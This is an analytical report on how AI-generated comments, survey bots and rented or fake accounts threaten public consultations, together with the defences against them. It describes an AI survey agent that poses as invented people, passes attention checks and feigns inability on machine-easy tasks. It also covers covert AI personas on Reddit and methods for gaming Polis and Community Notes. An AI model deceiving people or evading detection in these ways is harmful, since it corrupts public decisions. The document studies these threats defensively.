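An investigation found that the tobacco company Philip Morris International had used an AI writing tool to generate public responses to a European Commission consultation on tobacco rules. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* describes yellow posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code to scan. The code led to multiple-choice questions, after which the tool offered to write a first-person text that the user could send to the Commission. The company's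 name appeared only in small print, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), in which the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, summarizes the investigation. When the tool asked users which aspects of the issue mattered to them, only one of the eleven options favored stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected.

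Reports of the investigation often conflate two separate figures, one of which is how many responses AI wrote. Pointer ran more than 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged 35 percent of all the responses as AI-written, and 71 percent of the 786 Dutch ones. DutchNews gives about 30 percent for all 15 countries, but the National Committee's count of 22,500 texts is consistent with 35 percent.

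The number of responses that came from Philip Morris's tool is much less certain. Pangram can't identify which company's tool produced a text. Pointer linked the vast majority of the Dutch responses to the campaign, and the National Committee extends this to almost all the AI-written responses without giving a count. DutchNews reports that people in the Netherlands used the tool to write and send a text more than 700 times, but 71 percent of 786 is only about 558. Some users may have edited their text until it no longer looked like AI, or the larger number may include texts that never reached the Commission. The 35 percent figure can't be taken as Philip Morris's share of the consultation, because some of those texts may come from people who used a chatbot on their own, and other tobacco and vaping companies also ran campaigns.

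Philip Morris replied that users kept full control because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. The company accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they disliked. This reply has some merit, since people who use nicotine pouches have a real interest in whether the EU restricts the product, and a large response doesn't prove fraud. An opinion piece in the British magazine The Critic, about a separate EU consultation on tobacco taxes, points out that 4.6 million people answered a 2018 EU consultation on daylight saving time without anyone suspecting a conspiracy.

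The method is not entirely new. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26 percent of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from an industry-led campaign's template. Officials can recognize a template because the same sentences recur. But a language model can write each user a different letter from the same short menu of arguments, so the Commission sees what look like thousands of people independently reaching similar conclusions. The company's defense is also weakest here, because even if users approved their letters, a letter with an argument its sender never chose isn't a good report of what that person thinks.

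The Commission said it was very concerned and would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses, but it did not say how. Discounting every AI-written text would also silence people who used a chatbot because they write badly or in a second language.

### How far to trust an AI-text detector

A detector can wrongly flag human writing and can also miss AI writing. If *f* is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, *d* the share of AI texts it catches and *s* the share of all texts it flags, the true share of AI texts is (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). Pangram flagged about 35 percent of the EU responses. The table applies the formula under three assumptions about its accuracy:

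| Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught | True AI share | People wrongly flagged, out of 65,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 35% | About 40 |
| 1% | 90% | 38% | About 400 |
| 10% | 95% | 29% | About 4,600 |

The overall finding holds even if the detector is poor, because a third of the responses is far too many to attribute to error. But using the detector to decide whose comments to discard would, at a 10 percent error rate, wrongly exclude thousands of people.

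Pangram's real error rate is probably nearer the top of the table, at least in English. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested it on English passages from genres such as news, reviews and novels, and found that it wrongly flagged almost no human passages of medium or greater length. It made more errors on very short texts, and many consultation comments are very short. The EU responses also came in many languages, so results for English may not carry over to Portuguese or Dutch. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by non-native English speakers taking an English-language test.

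A convener needs to know whether a real person holds an opinion, and even a perfect detector of machine-written text can't establish that. The UK bots wrote no text, so a text detector would have missed all of them. In the EU, a detector flagged responses from many people who, as far as anyone knows, are real and submitted the responses themselves.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Officials caught the UK bots because they behaved unlike people. Later tests suggest that a determined attacker could avoid this mistake. In an early test in 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2, a much less capable predecessor of today's chatbots, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments the government received before Weiss told officials and withdrew them. People he asked to tell the fake comments from real ones did no better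 than guessing.

*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) tests an agent built to complete whole questionnaires. The agent answers as an invented person with a given age, education, politics and other traits, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types its answers with occasional typos. Survey companies try to catch bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, and the agent passed 99.8 percent of the 6,000 it was given. Some surveys also include tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for almost all people, such as reciting a passage of the US Constitution word for word, and the agent usually pretended it couldn't do them.

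Westwood then calculated that it would take between 10 and 52 such respondents, at about five cents each, to change who was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few were needed because the polls were almost tied. Overturning a lopsided result takes many more, but at Westwood's price, the 17,000 responses needed to erase the majority in the UK vaping consultation would still cost only about $850. Convincing responses would cost somewhat more because the UK form had 27 optional text boxes, but the 2017 broadband campaign paid about ten times Westwood's price per comment.

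The study measured what an agent can do, but not how many agents are already answering surveys. Westwood also tested the agent only against checks inside the questionnaire, not against proof of identity, which a panel company might require but a comment form seldom does. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, so conveners shouldn't expect attention checks to work better now.

### Coordinated AI personas

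An AI agent that joins a discussion, unlike one that fills in a form, has to reply to other participants, who have time to notice something odd. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that this may not protect discussions for long. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, work toward a common goal while varying what they say, and adjust to how people respond. They argue that a swarm could create the appearance of consensus, because people tend to take agreement among apparently independent strangers as evidence. Their argument is about what existing technology makes possible, and they don't document a swarm that has changed a public decision.

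Some experimental evidence suggests that the personas could organize themselves. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network in which some AI agents promoted a cause. In one version the agents knew only their goal, in another they also knew which other agents shared it, and in a third they could discuss strategy and vote on it. Agents that knew their teammates but could not hold planning sessions coordinated almost as closely as those that could. Knowing their teammates also made the agents' messages more alike and their timing more synchronized, which defenders could look for. The ordinary users were simulated too, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether real people would be deceived.

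Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, some in the voice of invented characters such as a trauma counselor, and nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. In a draft report, the researchers wrote that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. After an outcry over the experiment, they decided not to publish, so other scientists have not been able to examine the results properly.

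### What carries over to deliberation

All four consultations collected comments from people who never met or read one another's arguments. Any harm the floods could do came mostly from inflating the count, and the simplest protection was to ignore the count, as the US communications commission said it did. The cases therefore provide a lot of evidence about open entry but very little about whether a fake participant can persuade the others in a discussion.

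Open entry is common in AI-mediated deliberation, however. Bowling Green let anonymous visitors vote on short statements, and such votes are no harder to automate than a tick on the UK form. Processes that rely on written comments are more vulnerable to the tactic used in the EU case. When software sorts comments into themes and reports how common each one is, texts built in bulk from a menu of eleven options can determine which reasons the report attributes to the public, as well as adding to one side's total. An official who disregards the number of responses on each side but reads the AI's summary could still be reading Philip Morris's list of arguments, drawn from many different wordings.

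Choosing participants by lottery blocks this kind of flood, but an invited participant in an online deliberation could still let an AI agent write their contributions. This would be harder to detect than a flood, and in a group of 13, one tireless, well-informed persona might have far more influence than one comment among 80,000. None of the documented floods involved anything like this. Organizers can rule it out by meeting participants in person, but those who work only through text mostly have to trust that they would notice.

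Requiring proof of identity would have stopped the UK bots, if they were bots, and probably the forged emails in California. It would have made little difference in the EU, where the company says the people who sent the letters were who they said they were.

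## Proving who is a real participant and discounting duplicates

Conveners can check participants with anything from a puzzle on a web form to in-person check-in. Stricter checks keep out more fake participants, but they cost more, collect more personal information or turn away more of the people a consultation should hear from.

### Puzzles and private links

Organizers can detect bots by looking for behavior that reveals a program, as officials did with the UK vaping responses, or by setting a puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, that people should be able to solve but programs should not. Both methods are cheap and require no identification. They stop careless attackers, but puzzles have largely stopped working against others. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites research in which a program passed every challenge in a widely used puzzle system with no more attempts than a person needs. In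 2010, attackers could already hire people to solve a thousand puzzles for as little as a dollar. Designers have responded by making puzzles harder, which also keeps out some real people. Sites also more often challenge people who share an internet address or hide theirs for privacy.

A convener can instead send each person a private link that works once. This fixes a weakness of open Polis conversations, where one person can vote repeatedly from several devices or through VPNs, which disguise a user's internet address. In *What we think about Polis*, Agora Citizen Network concludes that Polis can't grow beyond trusted communities that receive specific links. Agora has an interest in saying so because it is building its own platform, but the weakness is easy to confirm. But a recipient can forward a private link to a lobbyist, and whoever compiles the mailing list decides who can take part.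 Private links work best when a lottery has already chosen the recipients, and they exclude everyone else by design.

### Official identity

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital wallet containing an identity record that is unique within that country. A convener who asked for this record could limit each resident to one response. But according to Porcelli, if people show the record in its ordinary form, sites can compare data and recognize the same person. From December 24, 2026, any site that asks for the record must also register with the authorities, which could burden a small town.

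Where no such wallet exists, sites often ask for a selfie with an identity document. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn that AI can fake these pictures and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Such checks also collect far more data than a convener needs. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require online age checks, where one company serves over 60 percent of the sites that verify their visitors. The company often collects face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

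About 850 million people have no official identity document. Others have one but would rather not attach it to a complaint about the local police.

### How a credential proves "one person, once"

A personhood credential is meant to solve this privacy problem by letting people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace what its holder does from one site to another, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

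They also sketch how this could work. Suppose a county wants to consult residents about roads and, separately, about libraries. The issuer first checks that a resident is a real person it hasn't enrolled before, for instance by inspecting a passport. The resident's phone generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to a list of valid keys. The issuer records that it has seen this passport, but not which public key belongs to its owner.

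When the resident comments on roads, the phone sends the county a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on the list." The county can verify this without learning which key the resident holds.

So far, the resident could send a new proof every day and comment each time. To prevent this, the phone also computes a number called a nullifier:

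*n* = *H*(*k*, *c*)

Here *k* is the private key, *c* is the name of the consultation, and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof also covers this calculation, so the resident can't invent a nullifier. The same key always produces the same nullifier for the roads consultation, and the county rejects any second comment that carries it. The key produces a different nullifier for the libraries consultation, and the county can't tell that the two belong to the same person.

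This protects only the credential. An internet address or a detail in the comment may still identify the writer, and if only a dozen people have enrolled, each has little anonymity.

Privacy also makes lost and stolen credentials harder to handle, because an issuer that doesn't know who holds which key can't tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly. But a new key produces a new nullifier, so someone who renews a credential halfway through a consultation could comment twice. The county could prevent this by accepting only keys that were on the list when the consultation opened, but that would exclude anyone who enrolls later.

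### Who issues credentials and who has one

The same anonymity can hide cheating by the issuer. If an issuer added keys for people who don't exist, nobody could expose the fake keys by tracing each key to its owner. Outsiders could compare the number of keys with the number of eligible people, but a modest surplus would be hard to spot. The risk is greatest when a government issues the credentials and also runs the consultation.

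Adler and colleagues want several credential issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part. But a site that accepts credentials from three issuers may let one person in three times. Such duplicates may be tolerable on a discussion forum, but they could decide a close vote.

The largest system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called an Orb. It announced 6 million signups in July 2024, and Porcelli reports that World counts about 18 million verified people. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money will help bring World's credential to Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In October 2026, World also launched tools for banks and AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). People in more than 150 countries can download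 the app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). Eighteen million is about 0.2 percent of the world's population, so a town that required this credential would probably exclude nearly all its residents.

Regulators in several countries have investigated or restricted World's data collection, though some have since lifted their restrictions. *Personhood credentials* has several authors who worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World. The paper discloses the connection and endorses no particular system.

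Porcelli proposes building on the EU wallet instead. A person would show the identity record once, to a single registered issuer, and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. But the strictest version, in which each person counts exactly once on each site, depends on components that nobody can deploy yet.

This kind of credential also doesn't show that someone lives in the county. Adler and colleagues note that holders could combine it with proof of residence. But each added fact makes the holder easier to identify, and no document would cover everyone Bowling Green invited, because the invitation included people who only spent time there.

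### In-person checks and rented identities

Meeting participants in person is the oldest way to check that they are real, and it doesn't require documents. At a "pseudonym party", organizers hold several gatherings at the same time, close the doors and give everyone inside one anonymous token. Nobody can collect two tokens, because the gatherings overlap. The method is expensive and excludes people who can't travel, leave work or find childcare.

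Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, tried to do the same thing online. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that this kept bots out during the period studied, up to May 2022, and that hardly anyone could run more than one account. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena also locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could still withdraw them after the sale, and doing so destroyed the account's verified status.

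So operators used real people instead, who solved the puzzles themselves but gave an operator access to their private keys, sometimes for payment. Each round brought rewards worth only $2 to $14, but by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts, and three of them controlled 19 percent. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

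A public consultation doesn't pay regular rewards, so the money for rented identities would have to come from someone who cares about the result. At Idena's rewards, renting the 17,000 people needed to erase the lead in the UK vaping consultation would cost between $34,000 and $238,000, compared with about $850 for AI agents. British residents might well charge more. Credentials would therefore deter a prankster, but perhaps not an industry willing to spend millions, as the US broadband companies were. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that World's credential works only to the extent that people can't resell it, share it or hand it to software.

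None of these checks shows who wrote a comment. A verified person can paste in a chatbot's text, and even someone who attends in person can read it aloud. Porcelli states that the proposed tokens limit how many identities a person has and reveal nothing about the content. Adler and colleagues even want people to be able to use their credentials to authorize AI agents. In a deliberation, that would leave the other participants unsure whether they are arguing with a person or with that person's AI agent.

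### How many fake votes a threshold can absorb

If some fake votes are bound to get through, a convener can require more than a simple majority. Let *s* be the share of votes that are fake, in a vote on whether to change an existing policy. At worst, every fake vote supports the change. Honest votes make up 1 − *s* of the total, so a majority of them is anything above (1 − *s*)/2. To be certain that most honest voters support the change, the convener must therefore require more than

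*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2

of all votes.

The fake voters could also all oppose the change. It would then get at most 1 − *s* of the vote, even if every honest voter supported it. That exceeds the required share, (1 + *s*)/2, only if *s* < 1/3.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 votes are fake, so *s* = 0.2 and the change needs more than 600 votes. If all the fake votes support the change, it still needs more than 400 of the 800 honest votes, which is a majority. If all the fake votes oppose it, it needs more than 600 of the honest votes, or over 75 percent.

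| Share of votes that are fake | Support needed among all votes | Support needed among honest voters if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| 10% | Over 55% | Over 61% |
| 20% | Over 60% | Over 75% |
| 30% | Over 65% | Over 93% |
| 33.3% | Over 66.7% | Impossible |
| 76% | Over 88% | Impossible |

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, prove the same threshold and limit of one third. They call a voting rule safe if it never adopts a change that a majority of genuine voters would reject. A rule has liveness if genuine voters can bring about any change when enough of them agree, however the fakes vote. They also show that no lower threshold is safe, because all the fakes plus slightly less than half of the genuine voters could then pass a change.

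The last row of the table is close to the UK vaping consultation, where officials flagged about 76 percent of responses as automated. A safe threshold would be 88 percent, but honest voters cast only 24 percent of the votes. At a threshold of 80 percent, the fake votes could pass a change with the support of one honest voter in six, and below 76 percent they could pass it with none. Honest voters could pass a change on their own only if the threshold were under 24 percent, and then the fake votes could pass any change too. The convener therefore has to remove fakes before counting. Out of 1,000 votes with 760 fakes, it would have to delete more than 640 fakes, and no honest votes, before any threshold could be safe and still let honest voters pass a change on their own.

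Shahaf and colleagues assume that everyone votes, but real people often don't, while fake accounts always can. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are fake and all of them vote, but only 180 of the 900 real people do, the fake accounts cast 36 percent of the votes. Rented accounts should also count toward *s*. Real people held all the Idena accounts, but the 23 operators would still have exceeded the one-third limit if they had voted together.

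The convener also has to know *s*. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a margin for error. This was more practical in 2019 than it is now, because AI can write a convincing profile. Contacting people directly is also unreliable because most may not reply, as the South Coast air district found.

Even when it works, the rule also has the drawback of protecting the status quo. With 20 percent fake voters, a quarter of honest voters can block a change that the other three-quarters want. That may be acceptable for a law, where the existing policy is a reasonable default, but a group statement often has no existing version for participants to keep by voting no.

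### Giving near-copies a shared weight

Thresholds don't help with written comments, where a campaign can make one argument look widespread by submitting it in many versions. Officials could merge exact duplicates, but language models produce everything from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments, so any cutoff for what counts as a copy is arbitrary. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes clone-robust weighting, which avoids a cutoff by making comments share more of their weight the more similar they are. The method was designed for news feeds, where a post's weight is its chance of appearing, but a consultation could use it to decide how much attention each comment gets.

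The method starts from a measure of distance between comments, and the weights add up to 1. Berriaud and colleagues require five properties:

- Positivity: every comment has a weight above zero.
- Symmetry: two comments have equal weight if swapping them, perhaps along with others, leaves all the distances unchanged.
- Clone fairness: the difference between two comments' weights is at most a constant times the distance between them.
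- Continuity: small changes to the comments produce only small changes in the weights.
- Locality: adding near-copies of a comment hardly affects the weights of comments farther from it than a chosen distance. The closer the copies are to the original, the smaller the effect.

To build such a weighting, they choose a radius *r* and link every pair of comments no farther apart than *r*. Comments with the same links, counting each comment as linked to itself, form a class. They give each class an equal share of the total weight, split equally among its members. They then average the weights over all radii from zero to a maximum, α. Their main theorem shows that the averaged weights have all five properties for any measure of distance. It also covers any rule that replaces the equal shares, as long as the rule meets simple symmetry and locality conditions.

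Suppose a campaign submits eight versions of one comment, and two people submit unrelated comments. Any two versions are 5 percent of α apart, and all other pairs are farther apart than α. With equal weights, the campaign gets 80 percent of the weight. With clone-robust weights, no comments are linked at the smallest 5 percent of radii, so the campaign still gets 80 percent there. At larger radii, its eight versions form one of three classes and get a third of the weight. Its average share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 33.3%, or about 36 percent. Submitting 800 versions would raise this only to about 37 percent.

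Berriaud and colleagues also prove a general limit. If the average gives every radius equal importance, then under the class rule a campaign's total weight is at most

(weight of comments within α of the target before the attack) + 2*m*²ρ/α

where *m* is the number of comments before the attack and ρ is the greatest distance between the target comment and any of its copies. The number of copies doesn't appear, so mass production alone can't get past the limit. But the second term grows so quickly with *m* that the guarantee means little in practice. With 4,000 comments, it falls below 100 percent only if ρ is less than one 32-millionth of α, which in effect means exact copies.

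Their simulations are more encouraging than the proof. In one, an attacker added 20 versions of a post to a feed of 26 posts. When all posts had equal weight, the campaign took up nearly half of the feed, but clone-robust weighting cut its share to about that of a few independent posts. This was a toy example with points on a plane, and they haven't tested the method on real comments. An attacker could also make the versions different enough that they no longer count as copies. How well the method would work against something like the Philip Morris letters would depend a lot on whether the distance measure compares wording or arguments.

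The simulated feed also contained six similar posts from independent users, and the method reduced their weight too. If 500 parents each write that the crossing outside a school is dangerous, they will probably use similar words, and clone-robust weighting will treat them much like one parent. Berriaud and colleagues accept that this is unavoidable when the distance measure doesn't distinguish a campaign from genuine agreement. Adding account information, such as posting times, could help separate the two, but parents who all write on the evening after an accident would also look coordinated.

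How serious this is depends on what the convener wants to know. An official who wants to see every distinct argument loses little if the parents' point appears only once. But an official deciding which crossing to fix first needs to know that 500 people raised it, so the county has to count people, which again requires checking who they are.

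## Voting tools that look for agreement across groups, and how organized blocs game them

Even when every participant is real, an organized bloc can turn out more people than its rivals. Some voting tools try to reduce this advantage through bridging, which ranks statements by support from people who usually disagree instead of by total support. Polis, which Bowling Green used, does this within a single consultation. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses bridging to decide which user-written corrections appear under misleading posts. Community Notes isn't a public consultation, but X publishes its code and ratings, so researchers can attack a copy of it and count how many accounts an attack needs.

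Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the idea behind both tools the "bridging hypothesis": a statement represents a population if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. The software can judge who is dissimilar only from how people vote, so a bloc can influence where the software places its members by deciding how they vote.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

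A Polis conversation starts with an open question and usually a few statements from the moderators, so the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements, which moderators may remove, but they can't reply to anyone else's.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains that the software puts votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most of the table stays empty because hardly anyone votes on everything. At Bowling Green's average of 131 votes per participant on about 4,000 statements, about 97 percent of the cells would be blank. The software drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times and fills the remaining gaps with the average vote on each statement.

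Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most. These become the axes of a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. The filled-in averages pull people who voted on few statements toward the center, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the center by √(*C*/*Cₚ*), where *C* is the number of statements and *Cₚ* is the number that person voted on. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". The map also leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a 2015 conversation in Taiwan about Uber, the two axes captured only about 28 percent of it.

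Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five groups, using the number that separates people most cleanly. The software receives no information about people's parties, ages or neighborhoods, and it doesn't analyze the wording of the statements.

To find common ground, the software estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together:

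score = ∏ (1 + *A*) / (2 + *N*), taken over all groups

Here *A* is the number of people in a group who agreed, and *N* is the number in that group who voted on the statement, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half for a group that hasn't voted yet. Participedia's *Polis* describes this score, group-informed consensus, as the tool's core metric.

Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on a statement, and 90 people agree in one group and 80 in the other. The score is 91/102 × 81/102, or about 0.71. Because the score is a product, low agreement in one group can give a statement a low score even if everyone else likes it. Small and colleagues intended this to protect against the tyranny of the majority.

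### What a bloc can do to a Polis score

The same protection can give an organized bloc a veto. Suppose 100 opponents join the conversation, all disagree with the statement, and vote alike often enough on other statements that the software makes them a third group. The software then multiplies the score by 1/102, which lowers it from 0.71 to 0.007. Total agreement falls only from 85 to 57 percent, so an official who just counted votes would still see a majority in favor.

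| Who joins the original 200 voters | Score | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.71 | 85% |
| 100 opponents, who form a third group | 0.007 | 57% |
| 10 opponents, who form a third group | 0.06 | 81% |
| 100 opponents, whom the software adds to the less favorable group | 0.36 | 57% |

Ten opponents with a group of their own do more damage than 100 who are grouped with other participants. But the ten can't count on getting their own group, because the software divides participants in the way that best separates all of them, and ten people out of 210 may not affect that division.

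A bloc also gains little by disagreeing with everything, because that lowers every score by about the same factor and facilitators mostly use the scores to rank statements against one another. To push one statement down the ranking, the bloc has to reject it while agreeing with other popular statements. But the more the bloc votes like everybody else, the less likely the tool is to put it in its own group.

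A bloc can also keep other participants from seeing a statement. Polis chooses each participant's next statement partly at random, favoring statements that have already drawn agreement. Under Small and colleagues' formula, a statement whose first 20 votes are all "disagree" is 441 times less likely to come up next than one whose first 20 are all "agree", other things being equal. A bloc can therefore have more effect if it votes early.

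A bloc may instead want to pass off a partisan statement as common ground. Suppose 90 of the 100 people in one group support a statement and only 20 of the 100 in the other do, which gives it a score of 0.18. If 100 fake accounts join the first group and support the statement, total agreement rises from 55 to 70 percent, but the score rises only to 0.19. Bridging works as intended here, and it would have blunted a crude flood like the one in the UK vaping consultation. But suppose the 100 accounts support this statement and vote like the opposing group on everything else. The software then counts them as members of that group. Total agreement is again 70 percent, but the score nearly triples, from 0.18 to 0.53.

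An attacker has to know how a group's members vote in order to imitate them. Polis can supply that information, because conveners may choose to show the groups and their typical votes while the conversation is still open. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see results as they vote, but discusses this as a source of social influence, not as an aid to cheating.

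The project is the nonprofit behind Polis. Its short page on manipulation, *Gaming Polis*, states that the tool can be gamed in several ways, that many would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data", and that describing them would speed up an arms race. It adds that a large turnout from one camp is valuable and isn't gaming. That is reasonable if the participants are honest, and hundreds of accounts with identical votes would be easy to find. Imitation should be much harder to detect, because the fake accounts would look like ordinary members of a group who disagree with it on one point, as plenty of honest people do.

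### How Community Notes scores a note

On Community Notes, volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta uses the same core algorithm. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model, which approximates each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

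The first term, *μ*, is the average rating across the system. The rater effect, *iᵤ*, is higher for people who rate generously, and the note effect, *iₙ*, is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their views. The last two numbers place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice mostly tracks political orientation. Their product is large when the rater and the note are on the same side, so it accounts for the approval a note gets from people on its side. X normally displays a note only if *iₙ* is above 0.40.

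The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty on the note effect is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The model therefore attributes approval to a note's quality only to the extent that shared viewpoint can't explain it.

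For a single note, this amounts to drawing a line through points on a chart. The horizontal axis shows each rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis shows the rating, minus the system average and the rater's usual generosity. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint. Its height at the center, where viewpoint is zero, is the note's score. The table applies this to a note with an average number of ratings, where every rater has average generosity and a viewpoint of either −0.5 or +0.5:

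| Who rates the note | Score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from both sides, all "helpful" | 0.57 | Yes |
| One side only, all "helpful" | 0.28 | No |
| Equal numbers, one side "helpful" and the other "not helpful" | 0.14 | No |

Any number of extra ratings from the same side would leave the one-sided note below 0.30.

### Faking agreement with a handful of accounts

Selvam and colleagues asked how many accounts an attacker would need to get around this. Four of the seven work on Community Notes and a fifth was an intern there, so they know the system unusually well but also have some interest in how secure it looks. They imagine an attacker who controls several accounts, can rate any note, and can study the code and past ratings, which X publishes with a 48-hour delay. The algorithm infers an account's viewpoint from its rating history, so the attacker can, without exploiting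 a software bug, build left-leaning histories for some accounts and right-leaning histories for others. When all these accounts rate the same note helpful, the algorithm counts this as agreement between opponents.

The researchers tested this on a copy of the system containing all the notes and ratings X had published by late January 2025, 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. They first trained a small model to predict a note's viewpoint and score from its text, since a real attacker would have to choose ratings before the official data came out. Then they added 100 simulated accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. The accounts' viewpoints ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers much of the range of real raters.

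Next they calculated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to pass the display threshold. They considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that.

| Note's score before the attack | Liftable with fewer than 10 ratings, viewpoints −0.4 to 0.4 | Same, viewpoints −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
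| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (threshold for display) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that attackers could lift up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes, assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated ones reached. With the range they did reach, the figure is 7 percent. The bottom row is more worrying, because nine accounts could have lifted more than a quarter of all the notes that fell short of the threshold, though many of those were already close to it. So small a group could not have lifted notes that raters had clearly rejected.

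The attack also works in reverse, since a few hostile ratings could push many displayed notes back below the threshold. In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score. If everyone who likes a note sits at about the same point left of center, one "not helpful" rating from much further left tilts the fitted line and raises it at the center. Selvam and colleagues rightly call this undesirable.

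They estimate that lifting one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. This leaves out building the rating histories, which would add $50 for 100 ratings from each of ten accounts at their rate of five cents per rating. The accounts must also be at least six months old, so an attacker has to plan ahead. Even so, about $80 is very little for a chance to influence what millions of people read under a politician's post.

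This analysis covers only the core algorithm, and X has other defenses. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way, and it checks what a note would score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. Both checks make it riskier to reuse accounts. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but the attack is designed to meet that condition. A note that gets through becomes more visible and attracts honest raters, who may vote it back down.

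The defense X added in response to this research resembles sortition. People can still rate any note, but X now also calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which contributors X asks. If X asked 1 percent of them about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the attack's cost in the researchers' model from $30 to about $3,000. Nobody has measured how the filter performs against a determined opponent. Requiring more identification or a higher score would also deter attackers, but would turn away honest contributors or delay corrections.

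An open Polis conversation is easier to manipulate than X's system. An account needs only seven votes to appear on the opinion map, and anonymous participants don't need an old account or a phone number. But a convener could use X's defense by asking a random sample of residents to vote on the highest-scoring statements and checking whether their answers match those in the open conversation.

### Suppressing notes

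In the best-documented real case, the news site Indicator found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservatives. They voted against 97 percent of the corrective notes on the posts they were protecting and wrote notes saying that no correction was needed. Notes on 84 posts disappeared at a higher rate than usual. It is unclear who ran the accounts. Some of their objections were correct, so part of the effect may have come from other raters who agreed with them.

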